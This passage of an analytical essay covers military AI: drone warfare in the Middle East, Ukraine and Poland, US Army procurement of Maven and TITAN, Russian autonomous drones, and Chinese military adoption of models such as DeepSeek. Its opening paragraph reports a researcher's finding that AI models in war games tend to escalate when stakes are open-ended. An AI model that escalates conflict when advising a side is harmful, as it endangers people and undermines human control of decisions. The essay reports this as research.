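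Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs war-gaming research at the Hoover Institution, raises a different concern, that AI models tend to escalate when the stakes become open-ended, according to the notes to *War Games and the Limits of AI for Airmen* (Schneider and McSpadden, 2026), an episode of a podcast for airmen from the defense outlet War on the Rocks. The finding concerns models that choose a side's next move, so it would apply directly if headquarters asked a language model what to do next. It has little bearing on an algorithm that marks vehicles in a photograph. A war game also differs from a real crisis, and because models change quickly, the Pentagon would have to repeat such tests with each model it adopts.

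### Three encounters with drones

The podcast's drone episodes are closer to the front line, and AI plays a smaller part in them than their listing among "future war" topics might suggest. Colonel Scott Wence, the guest in June 2024, commanded the 2nd Brigade Combat Team of the 10th Mountain Division. The brigade had returned in April from nine months in the Middle East. Its soldiers had been spread across eight bases in Iraq and Syria, according to the Modern War Institute, and had come under attack more than a hundred times.

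Few of the drones that militias sent against American bases were autonomous weapons in the usual sense. A typical long-range one-way attack drone flies itself to coordinates that someone entered before launch, but it doesn't choose the target. The defenders sometimes had weapons capable of more autonomy than the drones. The Army has protected bases in Iraq with a land version of the Close-In Weapon System, a naval gun that the Hoover Institution lists among weapons able to engage targets on their own.

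Wence could describe running a defense at eight places at once better than almost anyone. But the number of attacks measures only the danger. To judge how well the defense worked, one would need to know how many drones got through and what it cost to stop the others. Even a defense that works nearly every time can fail badly. In January 2024 a single drone killed three American soldiers at a base just over the border in Jordan.

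The October 2025 episode on Ukraine was about adaptation in small steps, such as altering a drone for a new mission, using it in a new way or improving jamming. *I Saw Ukraine's Rapid Adaptation Cycle in Action* (Hoagland, 2026), an MWI article, reports that when Russia jammed a drone's signal, Ukrainian engineers often had a fix within days and sometimes within hours. They changed frequencies, replaced antennas or found another way to navigate. An American unit with an urgent need may wait up to a year for a first solution and two years for full delivery.

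Those repairs also indicate that pilots were in control. Frequencies and antennas matter so much because a pilot usually steers the drone by radio. Some drones avoid jamming by trailing a fiber-optic cable, and others are semi-autonomous, with software that finishes the approach to a target the pilot has picked. Jamming gives both armies a strong reason to hand more of the flight to software, so software's share of control is likely to keep growing.

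Hoagland's comparison is a little unfair to the Americans, because changing an antenna is a smaller job than buying and supporting a new system for a whole force. The XVIII Airborne Corps's 90-day cycle shows that an American unit can move faster when the contract allows it, though 90 days would still be slow in Ukraine.

The episode of 15 October 2025 discussed the 21 fixed-wing drones that entered Poland on the night of 9 September. Polish and NATO aircraft scrambled to meet them. According to the Modern War Institute, several were shot down and others crashed, some deep inside the country. Most of the wreckage came from cheap Russian drones of a type that normally follows a preset route, often as a decoy. As far as anyone has shown, people planned the routes and no drone chose its own target.

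The drones were difficult to deal with despite their low autonomy. A preset drone needs no radio link to a pilot, so jamming that link doesn't stop it, and sending fighter jets after decoys is very expensive. Interference with satellite navigation can also push such a drone off course, which left room to dispute whether the incursion was intentional. But 21 drones entered in one night, which made an accident hard to believe, and the Polish government called the incursion deliberate.

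### Alex Miller and what the Army has bought since

In August 2025, Miller described small-unit experiments and new ways of buying that were meant to address the problem of speed. Maven supports the case for the experiments. By experimenting with it, soldiers turned a tool for intelligence analysts into one that artillery units wanted, and found faults that a written requirement would probably have missed.

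The second half has gone more slowly. Six years passed between the first Scarlet Dragon exercise and Feinberg's order to make Maven a permanent program. In the meantime, some companies worked at a loss or before they had a signed contract, which few start-ups can afford. Because securing the program's future took an order from Feinberg, the Pentagon's second-highest official, the corps's success does not yet prove that a good idea from a small unit will normally reach the rest of the Army.

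The Army has kept experimenting since Miller spoke. The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, reported that troops at Scarlet Dragon in December 2025 tested drones and defenses against them while sharing targeting data through Maven. One experimental aircraft released smaller drones from its wings. The department described the large aircraft as autonomous, which may only mean that it flew itself. The smaller drones were released to look around, which is very different from being allowed to choose what to attack.

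The Army still buys larger systems at its old pace. In September 2026 it ordered production of TITAN, a truck-mounted station that collects data from satellites and other sensors to help soldiers find distant targets. DefenseScoop's *Army's TITAN platform moving into production phase with $192M delivery award* (2026) reports that Palantir and Anduril, a defense technology company, will share the $192 million and deliver eight stations over 18 months, at about $24 million each. A system of this size needs more testing than a new antenna does, but this is hardly the bottom-up buying that Miller described. In October, more than a year after his interview, Hoagland was still urging the Pentagon to reward companies for adapting quickly instead of for meeting requirements written years before.

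## Research on rivals: Russian and Chinese military AI

Researchers who study Russian and Chinese military AI work from official statements, military journals, procurement notices, and wreckage and video from the battlefield. They can't watch units at work or interview their soldiers, as Probasco could with the XVIII Airborne Corps.

Officials and manufacturers have reasons to boast. Journal authors may not know about secret programs and, in China, may censor themselves. A procurement notice proves that a unit wanted something, but not that it arrived or worked. Wreckage is harder to fake, though much of the public analysis of Russian wreckage comes from Ukrainian intelligence, which has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons.

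In 2021, for example, the Russian manufacturer Kronshtadt presented a large drone, boasting that it would command up to ten smaller ones in a swarm. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, checked such claims for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Bondar compared official documents with interviews of Ukrainian soldiers and more than 150 Russian Telegram channels, and found no public evidence that Russia had fielded the swarm. By August 2025, industry observers thought Kronshtadt was heading for bankruptcy.

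### Bendett on what Russian officers want

Amble's 35-minute interview with Sam Bendett was released on 15 May 2024 as Modern War Institute's *Russia's Pursuit of Military AI* (2024). The Modern War Institute said the interview would explain how far Russia had got with military AI, how sanctions had affected its research, and how its military leaders wanted to use AI. The notes don't include Bendett's answers, but he had published answers twelve days earlier in CNAS's *The Role of AI in Russia's Confrontation with the West* (2024).

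Bendett found that Russian officers and military academics were most interested in better drones for reconnaissance and command, and in software that sorts data and advises commanders. The government also wanted AI for information and cyber operations, and he thought it would probably use AI in managing its nuclear forces. Russian military writers expected machines to eventually replace people in combat, but for the time being they wanted humans firmly in the loop.

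Sanctions had cut Russia off from established suppliers, and many of its IT workers had left the country. The government responded by funding domestic substitutes and turning to China. Bendett thought sanctions were holding Russia back only somewhat, but that it would trail the United States and China for years. Russia was choosing its investments partly by watching where the United States and NATO invested, which suggests it was trying not to fall behind. He warned that Russia might take more risks with AI if its leaders thought it was falling behind.

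Bendett relied mostly on public statements and Russian-language articles, which are better evidence of intentions than of practice. He acknowledged that it was hard to tell whether the Russian military had used AI in Ukraine, and that less information had been public since the invasion. He told Fox News that some of the predictions about removing people from combat predated the invasion, which has required huge numbers of soldiers.

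### Russian drones since the episode

Some of that uncertainty has since been resolved. Bondar concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous weapon in combat, a one-way attack drone called the V2U with a range of 40 to 60 kilometers. V2Us that the Ukrainians intercepted in June and July 2025 had cellular modems, so an operator could have stayed in contact. Those intercepted in October and November had no communication system. They carried a small Nvidia computer and reportedly ran YOLOv5, a freely available image-recognition program.

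A drone without a modem could be picking its own targets or flying to preset coordinates. The onboard computer and recognition software make target selection much more likely. In the best-known incident, in May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. This is weaker evidence because an operator may have been involved, as V2Us from the following two months still had modems.

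Simpler automation is far more common. The Molniya, a drone made of foam and plywood, initially cost about $300. It is only semi-autonomous, since a pilot locks onto the target and software follows it by its contrast and movement if jamming cuts the signal. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of one Molniya model in September 2025, compared with 400 of the better-known Lancet, which costs around $50,000. The Lancet's maker said one had hit a fast Ukrainian sea drone, but Ukrainian specialists who studied the video thought a person had steered the Lancet all the way.

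Russia has lagged in advanced AI, as Bendett forecast. Russian developers mostly adapt foreign models, including Meta's Llama and the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek. Sanctions have been less effective at keeping out drone parts. Bondar counted 705 AI-related components from Russian uncrewed systems, and more than half came from companies headquartered in the United States. In March 2024, the Carnegie Endowment had already called Russia exceptionally resilient to Western export controls.

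The Russian preference for keeping humans in the loop has held up worst. If Bondar is right about the V2U, Russia moved away from it within about eighteen months of the episode. Jamming explains the change better than any new theory of war.

### From Kania to DeepSeek

The podcast first covered Chinese military technology at length on 29 March 2018, when it interviewed Elsa Kania for the episode *China and its Quest for Enhanced Military Technology*. It reran the interview on 1 May 2019. Kania discussed AI, automation and railguns, which fire projectiles with electromagnetic force, and related them to the Chinese government's strategic aims. At the time, AI was one of several promising technologies.

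Kania later appeared on another podcast, Sinica, to correct American myths about "military-civil fusion," according to CNAS's *China's Military-Civil Fusion program* (2023). Under this policy, China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), draws on civilian companies and universities. The policy has become more important since 2018 because commercial companies now build China's best AI models.

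DeepSeek, one of those companies, prompted the next China episode by releasing its R1 language model on 20 January 2025. The Modern War Institute described the model's abilities as largely similar to those of leading Western models. The episode, *DeepSeek and the US-China AI Race* (2025), appeared twenty days after the release. In it, Amble interviewed Bill Hannas and Sam Bresnick of CSET. Hannas studies the kinds of AI China is trying to build, and Bresnick studies whether its military can use them.

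Hannas thinks Americans watch too narrow a part of Chinese research. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes state institutes looking for other routes to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across all kinds of mental work. One route is "embodied" AI, which controls robots, drones or vehicles. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with the American and European focus on large language models. Hannas told The Washington Times (2025) that bigger models alone would not reach human level and that "China gets this."

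Large models have improved a great deal since then, but developers have done much more than enlarge them, so nobody has settled whether AGI needs a body. The answer may not matter much to a military audience, because better control of robots and drones is useful to an army even if it never leads to AGI.

Bresnick's main evidence at the time of the episode came from Chinese military writers. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reviewed 130 journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA officers or researchers wrote at least 20 of the 59. Most of these experts believed the United States was ahead in military AI, while American officials worried that China might overtake them.

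Some of the complaints may be appeals for money. The vice chairman of a Chinese sensor-industry group, for instance, wrote that the country's sensors were poor and that the state should fund companies to improve them. Bresnick also treated recommendations as signs of weakness, because openly criticizing the PLA can damage a career. That is sensible, but an author may recommend better communications without believing the current ones are weak.

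Bresnick's emphasis has since shifted. In Foreign Affairs, *The Obstacles to China's AI Power* (2024) stressed the difficulties. *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), which he wrote with Probasco and Cole McFaul, was subtitled "The PLA's Tech Strategy Is Working." By then the three had read thousands of Chinese procurement notices. These are newer than the journal articles, but they record what the PLA wants, not whether it has overcome the problems its own experts described.

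### What lies between a good model and a stronger army

A model like R1 has learned a great deal from public text but very little about how an American submarine sounds. The PLA has to supply that kind of data, and the experts Bresnick studied doubted that it could. Experts at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that some military data existed only on paper. China has not fought a war in more than four decades, and its exercises lack the scale and intensity of combat, so a model trained on them may fail in a real battle.

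The next problem is integration, since a model can't help a commander if a drone's video never reaches it. The Chinese authors complained of weak data links, sensors whose information was hard to combine, and equipment that different organizations had developed without common standards. They also worried about testing, because no one can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it may face, and China lacked agreed standards even for the situations that could be tested.

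Officers then need to trust the software the right amount. The writers Bresnick studied feared that commanders would reject advice they couldn't understand, or rely on it too much. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) suggest that the PLA wants decision-support software partly because it distrusts its officers' judgment. If so, the software won't solve the problem, because weak officers are also less likely to notice when it is wrong.

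The last step is *training*, which Bondar considers decisive in Russia's case. Russian volunteers set up drone schools with two- to three-month courses. In August 2024 the defense ministry created Rubicon, a unit whose operators both fight and teach, and Ukrainian units soon noticed better Russian tactics. China is not fighting a war in which it could train operators this way. In *China Bets Big on Military AI*, Bresnick also questioned whether the PLA had enough technically skilled people and whether its centralized command would let officers make good use of decision-support software.

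The procurement notices show that the PLA is at least working on the problem. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024, many with small budgets and deadlines of three to six months. These short cycles suggest experimentation, much as they did with Maven. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. It isn't clear from the notices whether any supplier delivered what the PLA asked for.

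The evidence on commercial language models is also limited. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, found requests to use DeepSeek for translating, analyzing flight paths and controlling groups of uncrewed vehicles. They write that the PLA is already "deploying" such models, which requests alone can't establish, and they concede that they can't make comprehensive claims about adoption. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports dozens of similar documents, although Reuters could not verify all of them, according to BusinessWorld.

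Aaron Estes, a former US defense and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that the danger begins once Chinese models are "good enough," because having the best model then matters less. The V2U is evidence for his view, since a free image-recognition program was apparently good enough for that job. But a cheap drone doing a narrow task doesn't need most of the steps above, while finding and tracking an American fleet would require all of them to work together.

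### Chinese models and American chips in 2026

China's models are now close to the best American ones, and many are *open-weight*, meaning anyone can download and run them. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) reports that developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen by March. On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China reported that American businesses already used Chinese models widely and that no American open-weight model competed on both price and performance.

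The committees attribute much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models, usually through *distillation*, which means training one model on another's answers. A Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents found that military researchers had also done this, training defense systems on outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

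IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) reports that the PLA had specified DeepSeek for a cyber training facility, where it wanted the model to support "intelligent attack," but that the committees' investigators identified no live operation that used the model.

In December 2025 the Trump administration opened a way to license sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, but in April 2026 a House committee took up bills to tighten export controls on chips. McFaul and Bresnick favor tighter controls, arguing that the PLA uses models from commercial laboratories, so slowing those laboratories would slow the PLA.

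The notices show that the Chinese military wants American chips, although Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that it doesn't need them and couldn't rely on them. In May 2025, one PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100s, which the United States bars from export to China without a license. Sixteen chips are enough for research but far too few to train a leading model, and the notices don't show how many the PLA has obtained overall.

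Training a large model takes thousands of data-center chips, which are harder to hide than the small drone computers Russia has obtained, so Russia's success is a poor guide to whether these controls can work. Controls are much less useful against a model that already exists, because the PLA can run a released open-weight model on far less hardware than it took to train. Distillation also gets around part of the chip shortage, and the House committees now want penalties for it.

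### Whether to call it a race

The House chairmen cite Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, as a warning. American carriers bought its equipment because it was cheap and good enough, and Congress later had to pay billions to remove it. They fear the same will happen with AI unless the United States quickly builds its own alternative. People who see an AI race between the United States and China can also cite Xi Jinping, who urged the Politburo in April 2025 to "win the advantage" in AI (Jamestown Foundation, 2025). On this view, an American slowdown would give China the lead without making anyone safer.

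A critic writing in The Wire China replies that the race to AGI is really between American companies, which point to China when they want to avoid regulation. It is unclear how hard Beijing is racing toward AGI. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, quotes the American policy analyst Dean Ball, who doubts that the Chinese government is fully convinced of AGI's importance. Official Chinese plans mention exploring paths to AGI, alongside robots and industrial uses. That falls well short of a crash program, though Xi's words show that China intends to compete in AI more broadly.

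The Chinese writers' own views support the military version of the criticism. Most of those Bresnick cites thought that AI and related technologies could encourage preemptive strikes and make escalation harder to control, but they still favored building the weapons because they saw them as China's best chance of winning a future war. When experts in both countries believe the other country is ahead, both militaries have a reason to cut testing short. Bendett's warning about Russia is based on the same fear of falling behind.

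Bresnick wants the United States and China to discuss limits on AI in nuclear command, standards for testing military systems, and other confidence-building measures. Their first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, exposed tensions, and he doesn't expect binding agreements soon. He also supports chip controls, which some American experts quoted in The Wire China say have made cooperation on AI governance harder. Testing standards may be the easiest place to start, because both militaries want to avoid weapons that attack their own troops, whichever side is ahead in AI.
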